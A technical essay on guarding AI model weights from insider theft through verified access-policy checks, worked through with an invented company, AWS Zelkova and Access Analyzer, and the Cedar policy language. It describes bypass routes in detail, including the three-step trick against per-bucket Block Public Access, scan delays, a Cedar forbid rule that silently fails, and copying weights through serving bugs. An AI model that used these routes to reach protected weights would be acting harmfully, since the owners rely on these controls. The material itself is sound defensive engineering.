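
If the weights key's policy allowed any role tagged `weights = yes` to decrypt, rather than naming the trainer and server roles, Emeka could let researchers decrypt by adding the tag to the researcher role. Comparing the old and new versions of every policy would find no difference. Adding Dina to a group, attaching an existing policy to another role, and running a job under a different role can also grant access without changing any policy.

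For each kind of change, the company can either let only the gate make it or write its policies so that the change doesn't matter. The second is usually less work. For example, a key policy that names two roles and explicitly denies everyone else doesn't depend on tags, and it depends on group membership only if that affects who can use those roles.

The cloud provider can change what a policy allows by adding an action that an existing statement already covers. According to AWS, Block Public Access treats a bucket as public if its policy grants the public even an unsupported action, because S3 may support that action later. The company's gate could likewise treat an allow statement for `*` on the weights as granting actions that don't exist yet. Date conditions don't need this treatment because the solver already considers every date.

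### Four places for the check

| Placement | When it acts | How a bad change can get through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code-review pipeline | Before anyone deploys the edit | Somebody edits the policy directly |
| Check on saving | While the service saves the policy | The built-in rule allows it, or somebody switches off the check |
| Standing deny | At every request | Somebody edits the deny or uses an exempt role |
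| Scan afterwards | Minutes to a day after the change | The change is already in force |

AWS has published a sample pipeline that checks policy changes during code review. It works on policies kept as text in a shared repository. Each proposed edit triggers two of the custom policy checks, one against a reference policy and one against a list of sensitive actions. If a check fails, the pipeline posts the result as a comment on the proposal. After a merge, the pipeline runs the checks again and deploys the policies only if they pass.

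This catches mistakes while the person who made the edit still remembers why. But the pipeline processes only edits that go through the repository. Emeka could open AWS's web console and change the key policy there, so premise 3 fails. Premise 2 fails too, because the sample checks each policy on its own rather than the combined state.

With Block Public Access, when someone attaches or updates a bucket policy, S3 calls Zelkova, waits for the answer before saving the policy, and rejects it if it is public. Nobody can avoid this check by working in the console instead of the repository, because S3 itself applies it.

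A separate setting covers public policies that are already in place. It limits access to a bucket with such a policy to AWS's own services and authorized users in the owner's account. In one of AWS's examples, a bucket policy has three statements, which give access to an AWS logging service, a second account and everyone. With the setting on, the second account also loses access, even though the statement that names it isn't public. It regains access when somebody deletes the statement that gives access to everyone.

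Block Public Access has four settings, and none of them lets a customer define which access to the weights is forbidden. An AI developer that runs its own access system could build its invariant into the save operation. One that relies on AWS has to build a gate and make sure that nothing else can save the policies.

The company can do that with a standing deny, by attaching a service control policy to its organisation that denies everyone except the gate's role the right to edit the key policy, the bucket policy and so on. Service control policies now support the full AWS policy language, according to a post that AWS updated in September 2025, so the company can write the exceptions as it would in any other policy. Google Cloud's *Access change propagation* gives a similar example, in which an organisation-level deny policy removes a principal's permission to set the access policies of projects.

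A second standing deny could stop every role except the trainer and server roles from decrypting with the weights key. Neither deny checks the content of an edit, so neither can replace the gate. Service control policies don't apply to the management account, so the company should keep the weights and their key out of that account.

Scanning afterwards is the easiest option to set up, and its delays are well documented. AWS gives most of these figures for IAM Access Analyzer:

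| What changes | How long the analysis can take |
| --- | --- |
| A resource's own policy (external access) | About 30 minutes |
| Account-level Block Public Access settings | 6 hours |
| A multi-Region access point | 6 hours |
| A resource control policy | 24 hours |
| Any policy, if AWS's log delivery fails | 24 hours |
| Anything that affects internal access | 24 hours |

The last row matters most for insiders. AWS says an internal access analyzer rescans all policies every 24 hours, so if Freya gives the researcher role access to a bucket just after a scan, the finding can take a day to appear.

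Even a half-hour delay is too long, because a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can move about 2.25 terabytes in that time, enough for a model with a trillion parameters stored at two bytes each. A limit on how fast data can leave, like the one Anthropic has announced, would make the delay less dangerous.

Even a fast scan runs after the change has taken effect. Pulumi, which makes tools for deploying cloud systems, published *Running AWS IAM Access Analyzer at Deployment Time* the day after Access Analyzer launched in 2019, when the analyzer could examine only existing resources. Pulumi's example creates a storage bucket that anyone on the internet can read, starts a scan, waits up to about 30 seconds for the result, and reports an error. The delay does little harm when the bucket is new and empty, but it would be serious if someone changed the policy on a bucket that held model weights.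 AWS has since added ways to check a policy before deploying it.

The invented company should combine these placements. The pipeline gives authors quick feedback, the gate accepts or rejects each change, and the standing deny prevents changes from bypassing the gate. A daily scan is still worth running because it tests the argument. If the scan finds that a researcher can read the weights, at least one of the six premises is false.

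### Amazon's check on its own service control policies

Amazon uses a check like this for its own organisation. One mistake in a service control policy can affect every principal in a whole group of accounts, so an internal tool tests each proposed change before anyone applies it. Barnett and colleagues explain that the tool sends the proposed policies, together with the principals' identity-based policies, to IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer. It checks two things:

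- The change doesn't permit new access that should never be allowed.
- The change doesn't remove permissions that Amazon's applications need.

These are upper and lower bounds on access, applied to the combined policies rather than to a single document. Combining the policies matters because a service control policy grants nothing by itself. Removing a deny from one makes that document more permissive, but it opens access only where another policy already allows the request. Comparing only the old and new versions of the document would therefore flag nearly every relaxation, while the combined check flags only those that give some principal forbidden access.

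The second test is as practical as the first. Another AWS service, which automatically sets up resources in customers' accounts, uses the same analyzer to find out in advance whether a policy will block the work. Barnett and colleagues don't report how many proposed changes either tool has stopped, so the paper shows that checking in advance is feasible at Amazon's scale, but not how much harm it has prevented.

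### Two safe changes that are unsafe together

Suppose the company hires Hana. Members of the storage group can fetch the encrypted backup of the weights, and members of the on-call group can decrypt it. Nobody is allowed to do both. Emeka asks the gate to add Hana to the storage group, and Freya, who doesn't know this, asks it to add Hana to the on-call group.

| Time | Emeka's change | Freya's change |
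| --- | --- | --- |
| 10:00:00 | The gate reads the current state | |
| 10:00:01 | | The gate reads the current state |
| 10:00:02 | The check passes and the gate adds Hana | |
| 10:00:03 | | The check passes and the gate adds Hana |

Hana can now restore the model on her own. Each check was correct for the state it covered, and neither change edited a policy. If s is the state at ten o'clock, a(s) is the state after Emeka's change alone, and b(s) is the state after Freya's change alone, then the gate has verified P(a(s)) and P(b(s)). But the system is now in the state b(a(s)), which the gate never checked.

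The gate can therefore handle changes one at a time, reading the state, checking a change, and applying it before it reads the state for the next. Freya's request would then fail, with Hana as the counterexample. Alternatively, the gate can check several changes in parallel if it gives every state a version number and repeats a check when the number has changed before the result is applied. A code-review pipeline needs the same precaution, because an edit can pass the check days before someone merges it.

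Races like this arise only when the invariant depends on several settings. If the invariant is that the key policy may let only the trainer and server roles decrypt, edits to the bucket policy can't combine with edits to the key policy to break it. This is another reason to put as much of the invariant as possible into one document.

Checking changes in sequence isn't quite enough, because a cloud system doesn't apply a change everywhere at once. AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM* warns that changes to users, groups, roles and policies may not be visible immediately in every location. According to Google Cloud, a policy edit usually takes effect in about two minutes, but can take seven minutes or longer. A group change usually takes several minutes and can take hours, and adding someone generally takes effect faster than removing someone.

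Delays in applying changes can break the invariant even when the gate works perfectly. Suppose Gita moves from the on-call group to the storage group. The gate removes her from the first and then adds her to the second, and every state in its records is safe. But if the addition takes effect after five minutes and the removal after three hours, she can both fetch and decrypt for nearly three hours.

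The gate should check each change against the worst case, in which every recent grant is already in force and every recent removal has yet to take effect. More access can only make a secrecy rule harder to satisfy, so if the rule holds in this case, it holds in whatever order the changes arrive. The gate could instead wait for each change to take effect everywhere before starting the next, but at seven minutes each, it could process only about eight policy edits an hour, and a single slow removal from a group could hold up the queue for much longer.

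In the example, the gate would refuse to add Gita to the storage group until enough time had passed to be confident that her removal had taken effect. Google's estimates have no firm upper limit, so the company would have to choose a generous wait, such as a day. For availability rules, the gate should instead treat grants as pending and removals as complete.

### When the solver gives no answer

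If the solvers time out before deciding whether a bucket policy is public, AWS's Block Public Access treats the policy as public, which keeps the check sound. Similarly, AWS says that when IAM Access Analyzer can't fully determine whether a statement grants access to an outsider, it reports a finding that may be a false alarm.

This caution can lock out people who should have access. Suppose S3 has always judged a bucket not to be public, and one day the same query times out. S3 now treats the bucket as public and blocks those users, although nobody has changed anything. Some internet-connected devices also depend on these checks, so a timeout could keep someone with a smart lock out of their own home.

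This risk has shaped how AWS updates its solvers. It planned to replace CVC4 with the newer cvc5, and compared them on about 15,000 of Zelkova's harder queries, with a limit of 30 seconds each. An early version of cvc5 solved some queries that CVC4 could not, but timed out on others that CVC4 could solve. After a fix, CVC4 was still twice as fast on many easier queries, which mattered because users wait for the answer when they save a policy. AWS therefore kept CVC4 and added cvc5 alongside it. In another test, just reordering a formula and renaming its variables made some queries time out.

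Failing closed is less disruptive for the invented company because its gate checks only changes. If the solver times out on Freya's edit, the old policy stays in force and the server role keeps loading the model. S3 has to return a result while somebody waits at a screen, but a gate that handles a few edits a week could give the solver an hour. If an hour isn't enough, Freya can usually rewrite the policy with fewer wildcards.

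The exception is an edit that takes access away. If a thief is using a stolen session of the trainer role and the gate refuses Freya's new deny statement, the thief keeps access to the weights. The gate should approve some edits without a solver. In the key policy, adding a deny statement or deleting an allow statement can't give anyone new access, and a short program can recognise both. Bucket policies still need the full check, because deleting a public allow statement can give a second account its access back, as in AWS's logging example. Freya's edit might take the product offline, but most companies would accept that in an emergency like this.

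Removing someone from a group doesn't belong on this short list, even though it looks just as harmless. In one of Google Cloud's examples, a deny policy stops a group of engineers from editing projects' access policies. Removing an engineer from that group could let them edit those policies.

The check can also fail because it can't read part of the state. To analyse an encryption key, IAM Access Analyzer must read the key's policy and its list of grants. In AWS's example, a key policy that lets only one administrator role do anything with the key produces an "access denied" error instead of an analysis. The invented company's strict key policy would cause the same error unless it let the analyzer's role read the key's details. The gate needs similar permission to read every policy, group and tag in its model, and it should treat anything it can't read as a failed check.

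### Emergency access

The gate will eventually break or refuse an edit that the company urgently needs. Using an emergency identity to bypass the gate makes premise 3 false, but a company without such an identity could lose control of its own key.

The invariant can still cover this identity. It requires that no single person can get the weights or change the settings that protect them, so no single person can be allowed to use the emergency identity. Emeka could keep its password while Chen keeps the hardware token it also requires. Neither could then sign in alone, and the closure algorithm can represent this by adding the emergency identity only to sets that contain both men.

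The identity doesn't need unlimited power either. In most emergencies, the company wants to undo a recent change, so a first emergency role could be allowed only to restore the last complete state that passed the gate. The result of that check still holds if the rule and the list of employees haven't changed since. Restoring a single old policy is riskier because that policy may never have existed alongside today's other settings.

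After anyone uses the full emergency identity, the induction has to start again. The gate should block further grants until it has checked the whole current state, as it did on its first day. Passing this check proves that the invariant holds now, but someone may have copied the weights during the emergency, and only the logs can help determine whether that happened.

### Who can edit the rule and the gate

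In AWS's sample pipeline, the reference policy and the list of sensitive actions are files in a storage bucket. Anyone who can write to that bucket can widen the reference policy and then propose an edit that stays within the new limit. The edit would pass the check even though the solver made no error. The pipeline's settings and the code it runs also determine what the check permits, so the company has to protect them and the files as carefully as the key policy.

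Block Public Access had to solve the same problem. A customer can turn on the setting that rejects public policies for a single bucket, but AWS recommends turning it on for the whole account because of the following trick, which is open to anyone who can edit the bucket's policy:

1. They save a policy that gives them permission to change the bucket's Block Public Access settings. This policy isn't public, so S3 accepts it.
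2. They turn off the setting.
3. They save a public policy.

If the setting is on for the whole account, the last step fails. Somebody who can change the account's settings could still turn it off, unless an organisation-level policy overrides them. Each level protects the one below it, so with such a policy in place, only the people who run the whole organisation could remove the protection.

Scanners also need protection. AWS's *Manage an IAM Access Analyzer internal access analyzer* explains that deleting an analyzer stops the monitoring and deletes all its findings. An administrator could also remove the weights bucket from the list of monitored resources. The absence of findings then looks like a sign that access is secure, so the company should have a separate alert for changes to the analyzer.

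At the top level, the solver has no higher rule to check against, so people have to provide the protection. The company could still send edits to the rule through the gate, but with stricter conditions than for other changes. If Freya lowers the ceiling in the reference policy, "new and not old" is unsatisfiable, and the gate can accept the edit once it has checked that the current state fits under the new limit. If she raises the ceiling, the gate should show exactly what the new version would permit and require approval from two people, at least one of them from outside the administrators. The reverse applies to a floor, so removing required access needs the extra approval.

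The gate can't check new versions of its code this way, because they aren't policies. The company can require two people to approve each new version and then test it on the company's collection of known-bad policies. A version that accepts any of them shouldn't go live. The test will catch a broken gate, but probably not one that a skilled insider has altered to accept one particular edit, so the second approver has to be able to read the code.

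## Whether the formula and the solver can be trusted

The gate accepts an edit when a solver reports that no request can break the rule. Even if the company has written the rule correctly, that result can be misleading for three reasons:

- The formula doesn't match what the access-control engine does.
- The solver makes a mistake.
- Somebody gets the weights by a route that no policy controls.

### A policy language designed for analysis

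Cedar's designers could design their policy language to suit the proofs, whereas Zelkova's builders had to model one that already existed. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Cedar* that they kept the language simple enough to translate exactly into logical formulas. Cedar policies have no general loops, can't change any data, and can multiply a number only by a constant. Rego, a popular and more expressive policy language, is based on Datalog, a logic language for which no algorithm can decide in every case whether two programs are equivalent. Cedar's formulas stay within a decidable part of logic, although a solver may still take too long to be useful.

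Developers use Cedar to control access inside their own applications, not to protect AWS buckets and keys. The invented company could build a small service that hands out the weights and let Cedar policies decide who gets them. One policy might block requests from outside the company's private network:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"read", resource == File::"weights")
unless { context.network == "vpc-lab" };
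```

This policy has a dangerous flaw. If a request carries no network value, evaluating the condition causes an error, and Cedar ignores any policy that causes an error. The forbid rule then has no effect, and the request succeeds if some permit rule covers it. (A negated condition in AWS's own language would be true in this case, so a deny statement would apply.)

Cedar's type checker, called the validator, catches the mistake. If the schema declares the network value as optional, the validator rejects the policy unless it checks that the value exists before using it, as in `context has network && context.network == "vpc-lab"`. With that check, the forbid rule also applies to requests without a network value. Developers can skip the validator when they deploy a policy, but the translation to SMT works only on policies that pass it.

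The translation turns Cedar's numbers into 64-bit vectors and its text into SMT strings. It leaves the application's data unknown, including which groups each person belongs to. A proof therefore covers every possible group membership as well as every possible request. If the solver proves that nobody outside the trainers group can read the weights, the result still holds after Emeka moves people between groups. If the company tries to prove that Dina can't read them, the solver can return a counterexample in which Dina is a trainer.

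The guarantee depends on the application supplying complete data. Torlak (2026) notes in *SymCert* that all Cedar analyses assume that every person, group or file mentioned in the policies or the data has a record. Without this assumption, missing records would break nearly every interesting property. If a forbid rule reads a file's project from its record, and the company's service doesn't send that record, evaluation fails and Cedar ignores the rule. Someone the proof had excluded may then be able to open the file.

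### Groups that contain each other

Leaving group membership unknown can cause false alarms. Cedar groups can contain other groups, but no group can contain itself, even indirectly. A policy that permits a request only if the safety and research groups are each inside the other can therefore never permit anything. Without the rule that groups can't contain themselves, a solver would put each group inside the other and report a counterexample.

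A rule that no group may contain itself would remedy this. If the rule covers every possible group, however, the problem becomes undecidable, and the solver may time out or return "unknown". Cutler and colleagues noticed that a policy can refer to only a limited number of groups, people and files, so their compiler states the rules for those alone.

Write above(g) for the set of groups that contain g, directly or through other groups. For the two groups in the example, the compiler adds:

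- safety is not in above(safety), and research is not in above(research).
- If research is in above(safety), then everything in above(research) is also in above(safety). The same holds with the two names swapped.

The policy requires research to be in above(safety), so everything in above(research) is in above(safety). It also requires safety to be in above(research), so safety must be in above(safety), which the first rule forbids. The formula is now unsatisfiable, so the solver no longer produces the false alarm.

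The solver can still produce an impossible arrangement among groups that the policy never mentions. Torlak's tool fixes this when it turns the solver's answer into a counterexample. It keeps the memberships that matter to the policy and removes the others, which can't change the decision.

### Proofs about the model, tests of the code

In 2024, the evidence that Cedar's translation was correct was a proof on paper. Torlak has since proved it in Lean, a programming language in which people can also write proofs that a computer checks. The main theorem says that translating a policy and then filling in the values gives the same result as running the policy on those values:

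fill in(translate(policy), values) = run(policy, values)

Torlak first tried to prove this directly in another proof language, Dafny. The attempt produced about 8,000 lines for only part of Cedar, and they were hard to maintain. The Lean version splits the theorem in two:

- Filling in the values after translation gives the same result as filling them in before.
- When nothing is left unknown, translating a policy gives the same result as running it.

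The final step combines the two in four lines. Torlak also proved that every counterexample is real if the solver is correct. The models took 158 hours to write and the proofs took 505, or about four months of work for one person. After that, proving five complete analyses correct took one day. One of them checks whether one set of policies is at most as permissive as another.

The proofs exposed subtle bugs in the way the translation simplified formulas and handled errors. But they apply to the Lean version, and the engine that makes real decisions is written in Rust, a language better suited to production software. According to *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024), a program generates millions of random policies, requests and sets of data every day, runs both versions on them, and compares the results. Other tests check the Rust code directly.

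| What the tests look for | Bugs found |
| --- | --- |
| The Rust and Lean engines make different decisions | 6 |
| The Rust and Lean validators disagree | 4 |
| A policy changes when the software prints it and reads it back | 8 |
| A policy passes the validator but still causes a type error | 3 |

That makes 21 bugs, and attempts to prove the validator correct found four more. Some of the 21 were in the model. For example, the Lean version wrongly rejected "::", a standard abbreviation in network addresses. The two versions also measured the length of a text differently, and the team decided to drop that feature from the language because it confused people.

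Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that the tests missed, all of which the team fixed. The most worrying for access control was in the Rust code for `in`, the operation that checks whether someone belongs to a group. The random tests never produced an input that triggered it. Another bug made the validator run forever on certain policies. The tests had almost no chance of triggering it, but a proof exposed it.

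In June 2025, AWS released the translation and its Lean proofs as open source. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* says the proofs ensure that results "exactly match how your policies will behave in production". This overstates the guarantee, because only tests connect the proofs to the Rust engine, and those tests have missed bugs before. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints (2026)* describes a system that closes this gap by generating its enforcement code from the specification, with a proof that the two correspond, but its policy language is narrower. The paper still concludes that both approaches move trust elsewhere rather than eliminate it.

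For something as valuable as model weights, the company could run both of Cedar's engines on every request and refuse access if their decisions differ. This would be fast enough, since in the team's tests the Lean engine took a median of six microseconds per decision and the Rust engine took ten. A bug in the software that reads the policy's text could still lead both engines to the wrong decision, because the Lean model doesn't include that software.

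### What outsiders can check about AWS's main engine

None of this is possible for the engine that protects AWS buckets and keys. Its code is closed, and Barnett and colleagues say they can't share exactly how they translate their model into a formula. Their roughly 1,500 conformance tests are good evidence, but only AWS can run them. Torlak, who also works at AWS, describes Zelkova's translation as sound but not complete, and expects that the proof method used for Cedar would work for Zelkova too. AWS doesn't appear to have published such a proof.

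A customer can set up a test account, send real requests under various policies, and compare the decisions with those its own formula predicts. This is a good way to find misunderstandings, but it covers only a sample of the possible requests and policies. The customer also can't tell when AWS changes the engine's code.

AWS's translation is probably right for the ordinary statements that the engine evaluates constantly. Rare combinations deserve less confidence, since AWS's own documentation described two of them incorrectly. It therefore makes sense to keep the AWS policies on the weights simple enough to avoid such combinations. The company could let only its weights service's role fetch and decrypt the file, and put all the detailed rules about people into Cedar. The AWS policy it has to trust would then be very small, and it could analyse the larger Cedar policy with public tools. The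 drawback is that the service would hold the weights, so a flaw in it could expose them.

### Why "unsatisfiable" needs a certificate

A solver can wrongly report that a formula is satisfiable or that it is unsatisfiable. The first mistake is easy to find, because the solver also returns values for the unknowns, and anyone can put these into the formula and check whether it is true.

An "unsatisfiable" result comes with no values to test. It is also the result that lets an edit through. To check it, one needs a certificate, which is a list of small steps that lead from the formula to a contradiction. Take the earlier question of whether a researcher can decrypt under a policy that names only the trainer and server roles:

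(principal = trainer or principal = server) and action = decrypt and principal = researcher

A certificate for this formula could read:

1. The formula requires principal = researcher.
2. "researcher" and "trainer" are different strings, so principal = trainer is false.
3. "researcher" and "server" are different strings, so principal = server is false.
4. The formula requires one of those two to be true, which is a contradiction.

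A separate program, the proof checker, confirms that each step of the proof follows from the ones before it. The checker doesn't have to search, so it can be far smaller than the solver and much easier to verify.

Certificates for real formulas are harder to produce. Steps 2 and 3 use a fact about strings rather than pure logic, and a real proof may need many such facts about strings, numbers and bits. Solvers also rewrite a formula before solving it. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods (2026)* points out that a certificate has to justify these facts and rewrites as well as the logical steps. Otherwise a faulty rewrite could turn a satisfiable formula into an unsatisfiable one, and the certificate would only prove that the rewritten formula is unsatisfiable.

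*Sundance (2026)*, a paper on a new SMT solver, reports that cvc5 can write its proofs in several formats. Two proof checkers, Ethos and Logos, can read the CPC format, and Logos is written in Lean. A third, Carcara, reads the Alethe format, which covers fewer kinds of data. But producing proofs slows the solver down and can mean switching off some optimisations. As a result, people rarely check solver proofs, and the tools that verify programs don't check them at all.

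Speed and certainty can conflict, as AWS found when it tried to replace CVC4 with cvc5. AWS wanted the change partly to get checkable proofs of "unsatisfiable" results, but cvc5 was too slow on some queries for AWS to retire CVC4. In early tests, cvc5 1.0.0, which was better at producing proofs, was faster than its predecessors on some queries and slower on others.

Keeping old solvers protects customers from sudden timeouts, but it leaves more software to trust. AWS has to patch the old versions whenever it finds a bug in them. Zelkova also accepts the first answer it gets, so a wrong "unsatisfiable" from any one of its solvers can produce a false proof.

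The invented company's gate can use the opposite rule, since it handles only a few edits a week. It could accept an edit only after cvc5 produces a certificate and a separate checker approves the certificate. If the certificate format doesn't support part of the formula, the gate could require Z3 and cvc5 to agree. That is weaker evidence, but two solvers from different teams are unlikely to make the same mistake on the same formula. (CVC4 and cvc5 would be a poor pair, because cvc5 is CVC4's successor.) For a policy as small as the one on the `lab` bucket, a script could also check all 240 cases without a solver.

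### The falling cost of verifying the tools

A certificate makes it unnecessary to verify the solver, but somebody still has to verify the checker, the translation and the gate's own code. Such verification used to be too expensive for nearly everyone. Proving the seL4 operating system kernel correct took about 20 person-years.

AI is greatly reducing the work of formal verification. Anthropic reported in October 2026, in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases, Claude first had to fix bugs it found. In Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees*, AWS describes a scientist who used a language model with Lean to prove the correctness of a protocol that repairs stored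 data in its Aurora database. This took a fraction of the time a proof by hand would have needed. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* uses AI agents to build verified checkers for solvers.

Nobody has to trust the AI that writes such a proof, because the proof checker rejects any step that doesn't follow. People still have to read the statement the AI has proved. In one of Anthropic's examples, the statement is that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This is useful, but much narrower than "the gate never approves an unsafe edit". Proving the stronger claim would take a precise definition of "unsafe", which raises all the same difficulties as writing the rule.

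Even so, a company that spends heavily on training its models can now afford the cost. Torlak's figures suggest that a few months of skilled work were enough for Cedar's whole translation, apparently without help from AI. A gate for one company's weights might well take less work if its builders reuse Cedar's published proofs.

### Routes that no policy controls

Even with a perfect translation and a perfect solver, a proof covers only requests that reach the access-control engine. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge this limit when they describe the Amazon security tool that audits sensitive data. The tool finds all the ways AWS policies could grant access, but not necessarily all the ways somebody could get the data.

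Physical access is the clearest example, because a thief who pulls a drive out of a server sends no request for the engine to deny. Encryption protects the data on the drive unless the thief also has the key. But a machine that is answering customers' queries needs the weights in readable form in its memory, so someone who can open its case or attach a device to it may be able to copy them.

The cloud provider's staff are in a similar position. When AWS's storage service decrypts a file for a customer, the readable contents pass through machines that AWS staff maintain. The formula describes only what the engine decides, so it doesn't cover what its operators could do to the engine or the hardware it runs on. The company can encrypt the weights before uploading them, as it does with its backup, so that the people who run the storage service can't read them. But the weights are exposed again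 once they are loaded onto a rented server, and there the company has to rely on the provider's internal controls and its contract with the provider.

A proof about a policy stays true when credentials are shared or stolen, but it doesn't stop the wrong person from using them. If Chen lends his login to a friend, or a thief copies the server role's temporary credentials, the engine receives a request with principal = server and correctly allows it. The rule that only the trainer and server roles may decrypt still holds, but the identity in the request no longer matches the person or machine it is supposed to represent. Hardware sign-in tokens make a login harder to share, and short sessions limit how long stolen credentials are useful.

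Flaws in software that legitimately holds the weights are probably the hardest of these routes to close. The program that answers queries has to load the weights and read text from strangers. If a bug in it lets a customer run commands on the machine, the customer can copy the weights out of memory. The last access decision may have been made weeks earlier, when the program started, and it was correct. Proofs that a program has no memory errors, like some of those in Anthropic's project, remove one common source of such bugs. Limiting how much data can leave the machine would help with the rest.

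The gate is also software of this kind. It never holds the weights, but its role can change every policy that protects them. An attacker who controls the running gate can use that role to rewrite the key policy without calling the solver. The gate should therefore run on its own machine, accept only proposed edits in a simple format, and be small enough for its reviewers to read in full.
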